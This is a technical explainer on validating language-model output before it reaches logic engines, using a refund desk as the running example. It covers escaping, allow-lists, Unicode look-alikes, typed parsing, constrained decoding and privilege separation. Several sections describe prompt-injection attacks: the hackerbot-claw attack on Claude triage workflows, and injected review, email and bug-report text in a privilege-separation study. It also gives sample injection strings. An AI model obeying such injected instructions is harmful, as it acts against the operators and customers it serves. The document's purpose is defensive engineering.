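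Some of Prolog's printing predicates produce text that the parser can't read back as the same term. In SICStus Prolog, `write('a b')` prints `a b`, which the parser can't read. The ISO standard for Prolog has an option, `quoted(true)`, that adds quotation marks wherever the parser needs them, according to the Prolog Community's *Options for write_term*. But `writeq`, which uses this option, also prints the structure `'$VAR'(0)` as `A`, so the parser reads a ground term back as a variable. `write_canonical` adds the quotation marks without treating `'$VAR'` terms specially, according to SICStus Prolog's *write_canonical/[1,2]*.

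The printer and the parser must also use the same settings. Holger reported in *Bug in character escape handling* that SWI-Prolog had for 13 years doubled backslashes in its output even with escaping switched off. A parser with the same setting would read two backslashes where the original had one.

### Encoders and reduced grammars

The right escaping depends on where the text goes. Inside a quoted symbol, the dangerous characters are the quotation mark and the backslash, while in a one-line comment, a line break is enough to start new program text. A context-sensitive encoder chooses the escaping rules for each position.

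Hermerschmidt and colleagues generate such encoders from a grammar. The developer gives each kind of token an encoding table, which lists the characters to replace and their replacements. The program puts untrusted text into a syntax tree, and an unparser turns the tree into a document, applying the right table at each position. Developers can write the document as a template, which the software parses into a tree before inserting any data. *Why It's Nice to be Quoted* (2013) makes a related proposal for Prolog, a parser hook that lets developers process embedded snippets more safely than by replacing text.

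When one language is embedded in another, the encoder escapes for the innermost language first. Suppose the desk sends a Prolog query inside JSON. Prolog escaping turns O'Brian into `'O\'Brian'`, and JSON escaping then doubles the backslash to give `'O\\'Brian'`. The receiver has to decode the JSON before it parses the Prolog.

Hermerschmidt and colleagues tested their method on a web page that placed input in several HTML and JavaScript contexts. An automated scanner sent 100 attack strings and raised two alarms, both false positives. They also tried 11 strings by hand, and the browser displayed all of them as text. The test was small. Benedikt Westermann had found a vulnerability in an early version of their HTML table. A missing character in a table, or a replacement that itself contains a special character, can make injection possible again. The method also assumes that the receiving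 parser follows the same grammar, which real parsers don't always do.

Escaping stops text from breaking out of its context, but the text can still change the meaning of a statement from within that context. Hermerschmidt and colleagues call this "injecting down", and they call breaking out "injecting up". The remedy for injecting down is a reduced grammar, which accepts only the part of the language that an outsider may use. Developers can apply it to the input or build it into the grammar of the output. Checking the input is easier, but if later code changes or combines the values, only a restriction on the output will cover the result.

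A reduced grammar could allow only digits in the desk's amount field, which would exclude `450-300`. In the reason field, it could allow only four specific words, which would make it an allow-list.

### Matching against an allow-list

An allow-list check compares the whole string with each permitted value and rejects it if none match, so the engine can receive only symbols the shop has chosen. Injected clauses and stray capital letters fail the comparison without anyone having to anticipate them. The check doesn't catch a permitted value that is factually wrong, such as `damaged` for an item that is not damaged.

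Developers sometimes weaken the comparison because models add extra words. A substring test is the most dangerous shortcut:

```
if "damaged" in answer:
    reason = "damaged"
```

Searching the model's text for a permitted symbol turns "not damaged" and "undamaged" into `damaged`, the opposite of what the model wrote. A regular expression has the same flaw unless it has to match the entire string. In Python, the usual end marker, `$`, still allows a trailing line break, so `re.fullmatch` is safer.

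In March 2026, after the hackerbot-claw attack, Hamsen and colleagues published a sample workflow that checks a model's answer properly. It labels pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Claude reads the title from one file and writes a category to another, and it has no access to anything else. A script then reads the first line of the answer and tests it against this pattern:

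```
^(new-feature|bug-fix|documentation)$
```

If the line matches, the workflow applies the label. If it doesn't match or the file is empty, the workflow reports an error and stops. The step that applies the label receives it through an environment variable, so the shell doesn't parse it as part of the command. Like OWASP, Hamsen and colleagues advise treating the model's output as untrusted. They cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

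Hackerbot-claw had also attacked a workflow in which Claude assigns bug reports to Datadog's teams. Its two reports contained instructions that dictated Claude's entire answer, including the team, but Claude ignored them. One report named the team `hackerbot-claw`, which an allow-list of real teams would reject. The other named `agent-devx`, which looks like a real team and would probably pass. The attacker also wanted a short story in the answer's explanation field, which an allow-list can't cover because it is free text.

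### Normalising before the check

An exact comparison also rejects harmless variants, such as `Late` or `damaged` with a space after it. Normalisation converts these to a standard form before the check. The desk can trim spaces and fold case, which means treating capital and small letters as the same. Folding case is safe with the four permitted reasons, but on a datasheet it would merge mW (milliwatt) with MW (megawatt). The folding rules should also be the same on every machine. Under Turkish rules, a capital I becomes a dotless ı, so `WRONG_ITEM` would no longer match `wrong_item`.

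Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, often has several codes for versions of the same character. A conversion called NFKC replaces many of them with the ordinary version. The code must apply NFKC before it checks for anything dangerous. If a filter rejects ordinary apostrophes before the conversion, a full-width apostrophe, `＇`, passes the filter, and NFKC then turns it into the ordinary apostrophe that ends a quoted symbol. After the check, the only change the code should make is any escaping that the target syntax requires.

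NFKC doesn't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic а. If the desk checks a field against a fixed list, such a word won't match, and the worst result is a rejection. Fields without a fixed list are riskier. Suppose the shop has the fact `blocked(acme)` and a rule that pays any seller who isn't blocked. A seller who writes the first letter of "acme" in Cyrillic gets a different symbol. The engine can't derive that this symbol is blocked, so it approves the payment, and a clerk who reads the proof sees nothing unusual.

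To detect look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium defines a "skeleton" for each string. For left-to-right text, the algorithm separates accents from letters, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike from a table, and separates accents again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal.

Skeletons are useful only for comparison. The table replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase l, so using skeletons as symbols would merge the part numbers `A1` and `Al`. It also replaces m with rn, so `damaged` becomes `darnaged`. The code therefore has to compute skeletons for both strings being compared. It also has to recompute any stored skeletons when it moves to a new version of Unicode.

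paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* found that the look-alike table and NFKC also convert 31 characters differently. One is the old long s, `ſ`, which NFKC converts to s and the table converts to f. The word `ſold` can therefore become `sold` or `fold`, depending on which step comes first.

With four permitted reasons, the desk can leave out look-alike detection and use a lookup table:

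```
REASONS = {"damaged": "damaged", "late": "late",
           "wrong_item": "wrong_item", "wrong item": "wrong_item",
           "other": "other"}

key = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", answer).strip().casefold()
if key not in REASONS:
    raise ValueError("unrecognised reason")
reason = REASONS[key]
```

The code passes on the symbol from the table, never the model's own text. If the shop wants to accept another spelling, a developer has to add it, which is safer than having the code accept near matches.

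### Building the term directly

Even a permitted symbol should be passed to the engine as a value, as with Janus's input dictionary, rather than as code to be parsed, so that no character in it can change the program's structure.

In a question on the SWI-Prolog forum, *What is the correct way to assert a rule with Janus?*, a user tried to add the rule `happy(A):- rich(A)` by passing it through Janus as an input value. Prolog stored the text as data instead of adding a rule. A refund desk needs this behavior when the text is hostile.

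SWI-Prolog converts a Python value according to its type. A string becomes a symbol by default, a member of an `Enum` (Python's type for a fixed set of options) becomes a symbol with the member's name, and a list becomes a Prolog list. Code that decodes the model's answer from JSON should therefore check that the result is a string. Developers using clingo can also parse text by accident, because Potassco's *Clingo C API* lists `clingo_parse_term`, which takes a string, alongside the safe functions.

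Direct construction fails when the value is a symbol the rules weren't written to handle. Suppose the shop replaces the `suspicious` field with a `risk` field that should be `low` or `high`, and the rule requires `not risk(C, high)`. If the model returns `High`, the engine stores `risk(c17, 'High')`. `'High'` doesn't match `high`, so the negation succeeds and the desk can approve a high-risk claim. A lookup table would have converted the value or rejected it.

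### Why the table should be fixed in advance

Engines usually store each distinct symbol once in a shared table, which makes comparisons fast. If a program creates symbols from untrusted text, an attacker can fill that table. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Preventing atom exhaustion* explains the danger for Erlang, a language for server software that also has symbols. Erlang never removes entries from its table, which holds 1,048,576 by default, and its virtual machine crashes when a program tries to add a symbol to a full table. At 10,000 emails a day with one new symbol each, a desk written in Erlang would crash within 105 days, and an attacker could crash it much sooner.

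Erlang has functions that convert text to a symbol only if the symbol already exists. These prevent the crash, but the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation still prefers a lookup table when the developer knows the permitted symbols in advance. A running system contains many symbols unrelated to the field, such as the names of its modules, and the functions would accept any of them. In Prolog, a check that the symbol exists would accept both `approve` and `halt`, the command that shuts the engine down.

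SWI-Prolog reduces the problem by reclaiming unused symbols. Its *Environment Control (Prolog flags)*, from an older manual, says that collection starts once about 10,000 symbols may be reclaimable. But symbols have no maximum length, so 10,000 of them at 100 kilobytes each would occupy a gigabyte before collection starts. Newer versions let developers set a limit in bytes, though it is off by default. Collection can also be delayed indefinitely in a program with several threads. SWI-Prolog's *Memory Management* warns that "there is no guarantee it will ever happen".

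Garbage collection also can't remove a symbol that is still in use. If the desk stores each customer's wording in a fact and never deletes the fact, the symbol stays in memory.

By default, SICStus Prolog keeps symbols until it exits, and clingo keeps the strings that programs add to its table until it closes, according to docs.rs' *clingo_add_string*. With a lookup table, the reason field can add at most four symbols, however many emails arrive. No table can list every name and quotation in advance, so the desk can keep that text in its ordinary database and give the engine only the claim number.

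## Typed parsing and constrained decoding

A lookup table handles one field, but a refund record has three fields of different types. A schema covers the whole record by specifying its fields, their types and the values each may take. Typed parsing applies the schema after the model has replied, and either converts the text into values of the declared types or rejects it. Constrained decoding applies the schema during generation, restricting the model, token by token, to text that fits.

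### A schema for the refund desk

In JSON Schema, the usual schema language for JSON, the refund record looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item", "other"]},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1000},
    "suspicious": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "amount", "suspicious"],
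  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` introduces an enumeration, a closed list of permitted values, and the last line of the schema forbids extra fields. A parser for the same record in Python could be:

```
class Reason(Enum):
    damaged = "damaged"
    late = "late"
    wrong_item = "wrong_item"
    other = "other"

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Claim:
    reason: Reason
    amount: int
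    suspicious: bool

def parse_claim(text):
    d = json.loads(text)
    if type(d) is not dict or set(d) != {"reason", "amount", "suspicious"}:
        raise ValueError("wrong fields")
    if type(d["amount"]) is not int or not 0 <= d["amount"] <= 1000:
        raise ValueError("bad amount")
    if type(d["suspicious"]) is not bool:
        raise ValueError("bad flag")
    return Claim(Reason(d["reason"]), d["amount"], d["suspicious"])
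```

Suppose the model replies `{"reason": "damaged", "amount": 120, "suspicious": false}`.

1. `json.loads` decodes the text into a dictionary that holds a string, an integer and a Boolean (a true or false value).
2. The dictionary has exactly the three expected fields.
3. 120 is an integer between 0 and 1000, and the flag is a Boolean.
4. `Reason("damaged")` returns a member of the enumeration, which goes into a new `Claim` with the other two values.
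5. The shop's code passes these values to the engine as data, adding `reason(c17, damaged)` and `amount(c17, 120)` as before.

Bad replies fail at different steps. `9^9^9` and `450-300` are not JSON numbers, so decoding stops. The text `other). approve(c17` is a legal JSON string, but it matches no member of the enumeration. An amount of `"120"` in quotation marks fails at step 3. This check is strict, but the shop usually only has to send another request.

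A validator does less than this parser. It checks the text, returns true or false, and leaves the program holding the same string as before:

```
if is_valid(text):
    send_to_engine(text)
```

The code that receives the string has to parse it again and may read it differently. A later developer can also call `send_to_engine` from somewhere else and forget the check. If the function that adds facts accepts only a `Claim`, a type checker will flag any call that passes a raw string. Python doesn't enforce this at runtime, and other code could construct a `Claim` directly with an amount of 5,000, so the shop has to create claims only in `parse_claim`.

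Some code looks like typed parsing but doesn't check the type at run time. In *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema feature, a TypeScript example decodes the reply and labels it with `as Solution`, which only tells the compiler to assume that type. The guide calls this code type-safe as long as the schema and the declared type match exactly. Google's *Structured outputs* instead passes each reply through a validation library that builds a typed value, which is the better practice at a trust boundary.

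### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between these two events:

1. **Track the state.** The software compiles the schema into a grammar and records how far the text has got. After `{"reason": "`, only the four permitted words can follow.
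2. **Mask.** It sets the probability of every inadmissible token to zero.
3. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. **Sample.** It picks a token from the new distribution, updates the state and repeats until the record is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. Let x be the prompt, s₁, s₂, … the tokens written so far, and V_t the set of tokens that the grammar admits at step t. Then

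P_C(s_t | x, s₁…s_{t−1}) = P(s_t | x, s₁…s_{t−1}) / Z_t if s_t is in V_t, and 0 otherwise,

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in V_t.

Constrained decoding can also save time. Once the model has opened the record, only the characters `"reason": "` can follow, so the software can insert them without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that constrained decoding could make generation 50% faster.

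Renormalising can also create confidence that the model never had. Suppose a customer writes only "I want my money back for order 17", and the model, left alone, would most likely answer "I cannot tell". Treating each answer as a single token gives:

| Answer | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot tell | 90% | 0% |
| `damaged` | 6% | 60% |
| `late` | 3% | 30% |
| `wrong_item` | 0.5% | 5% |
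| `other` | 0.5% | 5% |

Here Z is 0.10, so every permitted label becomes ten times as likely. The enumeration has no "unknown" option, so the software must return one of these labels, and if it always takes the most probable token, it returns `damaged` every time. The engine then receives `reason(c17, damaged)`, the same fact it would get from a photograph of a broken spout, with no record that the model had put 90% of its probability outside the permitted labels.

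OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model always tries to adhere to the schema, which can produce invented values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases.

### Declining when the schema allows it

Adding an "unknown" option makes an honest answer possible, but the model still has to choose it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured how often small models choose such an option. The models had to pick one of ten tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee prepared two versions of each of 200 requests, one with the right tool on the list and one without it, and tested three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean.

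When the constraint limited the answer to the ten names and "None", the models became better at picking a tool that existed but worse at declining when no tool was suitable. Compared with free generation, accuracy on those items fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and clearly rose in none.

A grammar limits an answer's length as well as its content, so Lee also ran a condition that had no grammar but stopped the model after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. This recovery came mostly from making answers readable. Across the experiment, the grammar restored 698 correct refusals, 545 of which replaced output that contained no readable answer.

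These models are far smaller than the ones a shop would probably rent, and Lee makes no claim about larger ones. In the experiment, the share of probability that the mask removes was strongly related to the harm done on an item when that share was above about 0.48, and unrelated below that. In the refund example the share is 0.90. A shop that runs its own model could compute it for every claim and send claims with a high share to a clerk.

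### Committing too early

Masking works one token at a time, so it can make a model output a label to which the model gave little probability. Suppose the teapot is intact but its box arrived crushed, and the model gives 60% to `damaged box only`, 2% to plain `damaged`, 30% to `other`, 5% to `late` and 3% to `wrong_item`.

The grammar allows the first word of every answer, so the mask removes nothing at first, and the model writes `damaged` with probability 62%. The grammar then allows only the closing quotation mark, so the desk records `damaged` 62% of the time, although the model gave that complete label a probability of 2%. If the software had compared complete labels, `damaged` would have received 2/40, or 5%, because the four permitted labels together held 40% of the probability.

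*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates the effect with three-digit binary strings that must contain exactly one 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each step, it should produce 001, 010 and 100 equally often. Token-by-token masking produces 100 half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only 00 can follow a 1. The distortion grows with the imbalance between branches. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string that should appear one time in 17 appears half the time.

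With four labels, a shop with access to the model's probabilities can avoid this simply by scoring each complete label and renormalising over the four scores. It could also choose labels that are unlikely to begin a longer answer, such as `item_damaged`.

### Effect on answer quality

Researchers have disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. For most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, asking for structured output lowered accuracy, with or without constrained decoding. This suggests that the request for a format is a cause, since the model has to solve the problem and produce valid structure in the same output. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

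Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained decoding on eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using identical prompts and formats. Constrained decoding did as well or better in every comparison, and ruling out invalid answers gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Geng and colleagues had earlier found gains of up to 4% on downstream tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't reduce the probability of the right answer, provided that the schema admits it. If the right answer is Y, with T tokens, then

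P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y),

because no Z exceeds 1. The theorem is sound, but it offers a refund desk less comfort than it seems to. For the crushed box, the right label is `other`, whose probability is 30% before masking and 30% after. Meanwhile the false label `damaged` goes from 2% to 62%. Accuracy counts an unreadable answer and a false label as equally wrong, whereas the shop loses a clerk's minute on the first and the price of a teapot on the second. And for the email that gave no reason, the right answer is "I cannot tell". The schema excludes it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

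A rigid schema can also hurt small models, because they may need to write out intermediate steps that it leaves no room for. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *The Format Tax* found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports a version that always produced the right format using 5 to 20 extra tokens.

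A developer can get some of the same benefit by placing a short explanation field before `reason`, since the model writes fields in order. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide for Claude notes that required fields come before optional ones, so the explanation has to be required. It also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse. The shop's code should drop the explanation before building any facts, because it is free text from an untrusted source.

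### What providers enforce

A provider may not enforce all of the schema it is sent. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six constrained-decoding systems on them. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. A system has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its outputs in the experiment comply with the schema. It has true coverage if it permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. Testing can't establish true coverage because a schema usually permits infinitely many outputs.

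The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's systems supported the fewest schemas on nearly every dataset but had very high compliance rates, meaning the schemas they accepted almost always worked. A provider that openly rejects a feature is easier to build on than one that accepts the feature and ignores it.

Whether limits on the `amount` field are enforced depends on the provider. By 2026, OpenAI and Google both listed `minimum` and `maximum` as supported, though OpenAI excludes fine-tuned models. Anthropic doesn't support them and returns an error if a schema contains them. Most of its libraries avoid the error by moving the bounds from the schema to the field's description, where they are only a hint to the model. Some library functions then check the reply against the original bounds, but others don't, so an amount of 5,000 can get through even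 if the developer set a limit of 1,000. Similarly, Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists `maxLength` and limits on the number of properties as constraints its service doesn't enforce.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumeration values, so the model may return `Conversation Topic 3` where the schema has `Conversation topic 3`, and the request still finishes without an error. Most such changes occur in values that contain spaces. The refund labels contain none, but `parse_claim` would reject `Late` if the model returned it. A case-insensitive lookup table would accept it.

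Typed parsing and constrained decoding do not check whether the values are true. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a checked answer. The researchers produced some of the texts by converting scanned documents and meeting recordings. GPT-5.4 complied with the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the values right, and only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of values right, and the best on the much longer meeting transcripts got 23.7%.

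Two features of the test lower these numbers. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and they required an exact match, so "United States" scored zero where the answer was "American". A field with four labels avoids the exact-match problem. But a rule usually depends on several fields at once, so the share of fully correct records is the more relevant figure.

### Replies that break the schema

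Constrained decoding governs the tokens that a model writes, and a reply can go wrong in other ways. A model may reach its length limit in the middle of a record. If the true amount is 450, the text might end like this:

```
{"reason": "damaged", "amount": 45
```

A strict JSON parser rejects this. Some developers use lenient parsers that add the missing bracket, which yields an amount of 45, well within the shop's limit. Here `parse_claim` would detect that `suspicious` is missing, but if `amount` were the last field, the repaired record would pass every check. Code that processes a reply while it is still arriving has the same problem, because every prefix of 450 is also a number.

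Refusals are another exception. If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, the service still returns a success code, and the text may not match the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field, and its content filter can also cut a reply short. Anyone who can write to the refund desk can try to provoke a refusal by putting alarming material in an email. The code should therefore check why the model stopped before it reads the text.

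Providers' software also has faults. In 2026, posters on OpenAI's community forum reported in thread titles that JSON output was sometimes joined to a second copy of itself, and that string values contained stray tokens. A parser that reads only the first object would hide the duplication. Stray tokens would corrupt a free-text field, but a check against an enumeration would reject them.

**Duplicate keys.** The JSON standard recommends that the names in an object be unique but doesn't specify what a parser should do with duplicates. Python's parser keeps the last value, so `{"suspicious": true, "suspicious": false}` becomes false, and `parse_claim` as written can't detect the duplicate. To fix this, `parse_claim` can pass `json.loads` an `object_pairs_hook` function that receives every name-value pair and raises an error when a name repeats.

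Many libraries silently convert values to the expected type instead of rejecting them. Pydantic, a popular Python library for typed data, accepts the string `"120"` as an integer and `"no"` as false by default, though its strict mode turns off most conversions. Handwritten conversions are riskier. In Python, `bool("false")` is true because any non-empty string counts as true, and `bool(None)` is false. If a model returns `null` because it can't determine whether a claim is suspicious, that conversion would clear the claim. Python also treats `True` as the integer 1, which is why `parse_claim` compares exact types.

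JSON doesn't limit the number of digits in a number, but JavaScript's ordinary number type represents every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³. It reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so two different order numbers can become the same. Order numbers should therefore be strings. Fractions can lose precision too, and most parsers read 200.00000000000000001 as exactly 200. A shop that needs cents can store amounts as whole numbers of cents. Python's parser also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), for which every ordering comparison is false, so a check that rejects amounts above 1000 lets it through. Accepting only amounts between 0 and 1000 blocks it.

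**Two parsers.** The most serious failures occur when one program approves a document and another acts on it. Go's standard JSON library ignores case when it matches field names. Suppose a Python service validates this reply with a schema that permits extra fields, then forwards the text to a service written in Go:

```
{"suspicious": true, "Suspicious": false}
```

The validator finds a suspicious claim with an unknown extra field, while the Go program finds one field set twice and keeps the value `false`. Both programs behave as documented. Forbidding extra fields blocks this document, but the general remedy is to parse once and pass on the typed value. If the second program needs text, the first should write new JSON from the `Claim` and discard the original.

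Programs can also interpret the same schema differently. OpenAI's guide shows how to make a temperature unit optional by declaring its type as `["string", "null"]`, with an enumeration of `F` and `C`. Under the JSON Schema standard, `null` would also have to appear in the enumeration, so a standard validator would reject a `null` unit, which the guide presents as permitted.

### Type-directed privilege separation

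Typed fields can also protect a second language model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, which are language models that take actions such as buying a product or editing a file. It builds on an existing design in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't act, and a privileged model takes the actions without ever reading that text. In the standard version, the privileged model receives only opaque variables, which it can pass along without seeing their contents, much as the refund engine handles a claim number while the email stays in the database. The privileged model therefore can't base a decision on what the text contains.

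Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model return values of four types: integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans, and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. The model can combine these in arrays and objects but can't return free text. They cap the length of arrays so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers. An attacker could also hide a message in an unbounded integer, since a hundred digits can encode about forty characters, so developers should bound integers too. The providers' schema features enforce the types.

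They tested the design on three tasks, each time with and without the defence.

The first was an **online shopping agent** that handled 500 requests in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack was text hidden in one review that called the product a banned substance and told the agent to go back a page.

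In the second, a **calendar agent** arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the emails into a list of time slots from a fixed set and kept the meeting's description in an opaque variable. The attacker replied to the agent with a request for the user's whole calendar.

The third was a **bug-fixing agent** with 180 real bug reports from open-source projects. It needed a much richer record, in which the quarantined model chose a category of bug and an expected difficulty from fixed lists, then listed suspicious regions of code by file number, first and last line, and role. A planner that never saw the report used this record to write three plans for a fix. A quarantined judge that saw the report returned only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then worked from the record and the chosen plan. The attack tried to make the agent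 add an extra file to the project's main folder.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce task success when a few numbers or time slots could hold everything the task needed. It reduced the bug fixer's successes by about a third, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the role of ordinary language in explaining a bug. They also needed a lot of trial and error to find a record that worked this well. A refund policy that depends on how a customer describes the damage would face a similar loss.

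The zeros follow from the design, and the experiments only confirm them. A field that holds a line number can't carry a request to create a file, whatever the quarantined model does after reading the request. Jacob and colleagues explicitly limit this claim to instructions. Their threat model excludes attempts to mislead a model with false input, and they list misinformation as a limitation, since an attacker could persuade the quarantined model to return a misleading record.

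None of their three attacks tried this. Each asked the quarantined model for an action it could neither take nor pass on, rather than for a low score, a false time slot or the wrong line number. Watson and colleagues' attacks on industrial documents did ask for false values, and even the most resistant model often supplied them. The shopping agent has some protection because a single false score barely moves a median, but an attacker who writes more than half the reviews can set the median.

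*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) uses an agent that collects invoices to illustrate the risk that remains when a model's output is restricted. An isolated model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still write a malicious file that the model marks as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by supplying an actual invoice.

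A dishonest customer at the refund desk likewise gains no more from injecting `damaged` than from lying. The seller's hidden line in a courier report is different, because it can change an honest customer's reason to `other` and still produce a valid record.

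## Checking parsed facts against the domain and the source text

Suppose the refund desk adds an `order` field, because customers usually give an order number in their emails. A typed parser accepts any integer there, including the number of an order that doesn't exist, belongs to another customer or cost far less than the amount claimed. The code has to compare the record with the shop's data to catch these errors, and with the email to catch a reason that the customer never gave.

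### Three levels of checks in a shopping assistant

The shopping assistant that Alviano and colleagues describe compares parsed facts with both the domain and the source text. It runs on LLMASP, a framework that connects language models to answer set programming. The web page's author labels each field and button that the assistant may use and lists its permitted options or numeric range. The validator checks the parsed facts against these labels.

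The request for blue cashmere coats under €1500 ends with the words "for a business meeting". The model turns it into four facts:

```
filter_by("price", "lte", 1500).
filter_by("color", "eq", "Blue").
filter_by("material", "contains", "cashmere").
filter_by("category", "eq", "Coats").
```

It returns nothing for the business meeting because the product table has no column for occasions. The facts then go through three levels of checks.

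**Level 0** checks syntax and the number of arguments. For example, `filter_by("color", "Blue")` fails because it lacks an operator.

**Level 1** checks values. It compares text with the column's options by fuzzy matching, which accepts a near match and replaces it with the official spelling. It also compares numbers with the column's range, which for prices is 830 to 5200. The paper's diagram labels this "range clamping", which normally means moving a number to the nearest limit. Rejecting an out-of-range number is safer, because if a user asked for coats under €500, clamping would raise the filter to 830 and the page would show coats the user had ruled out.

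**Level 2** gives the facts to an answer set solver, along with the page's columns and the words of the request. Alviano and colleagues print two of its constraints, which in words are:

- Reject the facts if a filter names a column that the table doesn't have.
- Reject the facts if a filter on a column with fixed options has a value containing any word that the request lacks.

All four facts pass. If the model had turned the business meeting into a filter on an `occasion` column, the constraint on columns would have rejected it. If the model had set the category to `Suits`, that constraint would have allowed it, since the shop sells suits. But the word "suits" doesn't occur in the request, so the constraint on words would have made the program unsatisfiable. The assistant would then have stopped and shown the user an error message.

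When the facts pass the checks, the assistant opens the filter panel and fills it in, but only the user can press the button that applies the filters. A wrong filter therefore does the user little harm. A refund desk that pays automatically has no one to approve the payment first.

Alviano and colleagues conclude that these checks neutralise hallucinations, but they leave evaluation to future work. Nobody has measured how many wrong facts the validator catches or how many correct ones it rejects. In *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation*, Alviano, Grillo and colleagues tested the extractor that supplies the facts. Its best F1 score was 98.1%, with Llama 3.1 70B. F1 combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are extracted. The test texts came from templates, and none was written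 to mislead the model.

That extractor also ignores anything in the model's reply that isn't a fact. If this drops a filter, the shopper can add it, but a refund desk that ignored a malformed `suspicious` fact could approve the claim.

### How fuzzy matching picks the wrong symbol

Fuzzy matching compares spelling, and words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings. Suppose a customer types "boats" instead of "boots", and the shop sells both boots and coats. Each category differs from "boats" by one letter. Python's standard fuzzy-matching function, `get_close_matches`, scores both at 0.8 and breaks the tie in favour of the word that comes later in the alphabet. The engine then receives `coats`, which is a valid category but not the one the customer meant.

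The same function makes a worse mistake at the refund desk, where it scores "undamaged" against `damaged` at 0.875. This is far above its default cutoff of 0.6, so it accepts the match, as a substring search would. A cutoff of 0.9 would prevent this, but it would also reject "lte", an obvious typo for `late` that scores 0.857. Fuzzy matching is even less suitable for order numbers, because one mistyped digit often produces another customer's order number.

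Alviano, Dodaro and Zamayla (2022), in *ValAsp*, argue against repairing malformed facts, using the example `date(1982,123)`. A comma is missing, so the date could be 23 January or 3 December. They want the program to stop and report the error. If a request to a shopping assistant could mean either boots or coats, the assistant can offer both and let the customer choose with one click.

Fuzzy matching can also interfere with the constraint on words. If level 2 checks the repaired value, it rejects even the correct repair, because the customer wrote "boats", not "boots". If it checks the model's original text, it can't detect a wrong repair.

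### Requiring the words to occur in the text

The rule that rejected `Suits` is an example of lexical anchoring, which requires a value's words to occur in the source text. It catches values that a model invents and takes almost no compute, but it can also reject correct values and accept wrong ones.

A strict anchor can reject a correct paraphrase because the parsed word doesn't appear in the source text. If the user asks for a "navy overcoat", `Blue` and `Coats` are sensible filters, but neither word is in the request. Even "a blue coat" fails if the code doesn't treat "coat" and "coats" as the same word. At the refund desk, "the spout had snapped off" supports the value `damaged`, but a strict anchor would reject that value.

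A value passes even when the text negates it. "Any colour except blue" contains "blue", and "it wasn't damaged, just late" supports `damaged` as well as `late`. A word can also come from the wrong part of the request, as when someone wants a blue coat to go with grey shoes and the model filters for grey coats. The LLMASP constraint covers only columns with fixed options, so nothing compares the price with the request. If the model misread €1500 as 5100, the wrong price would pass all three levels.

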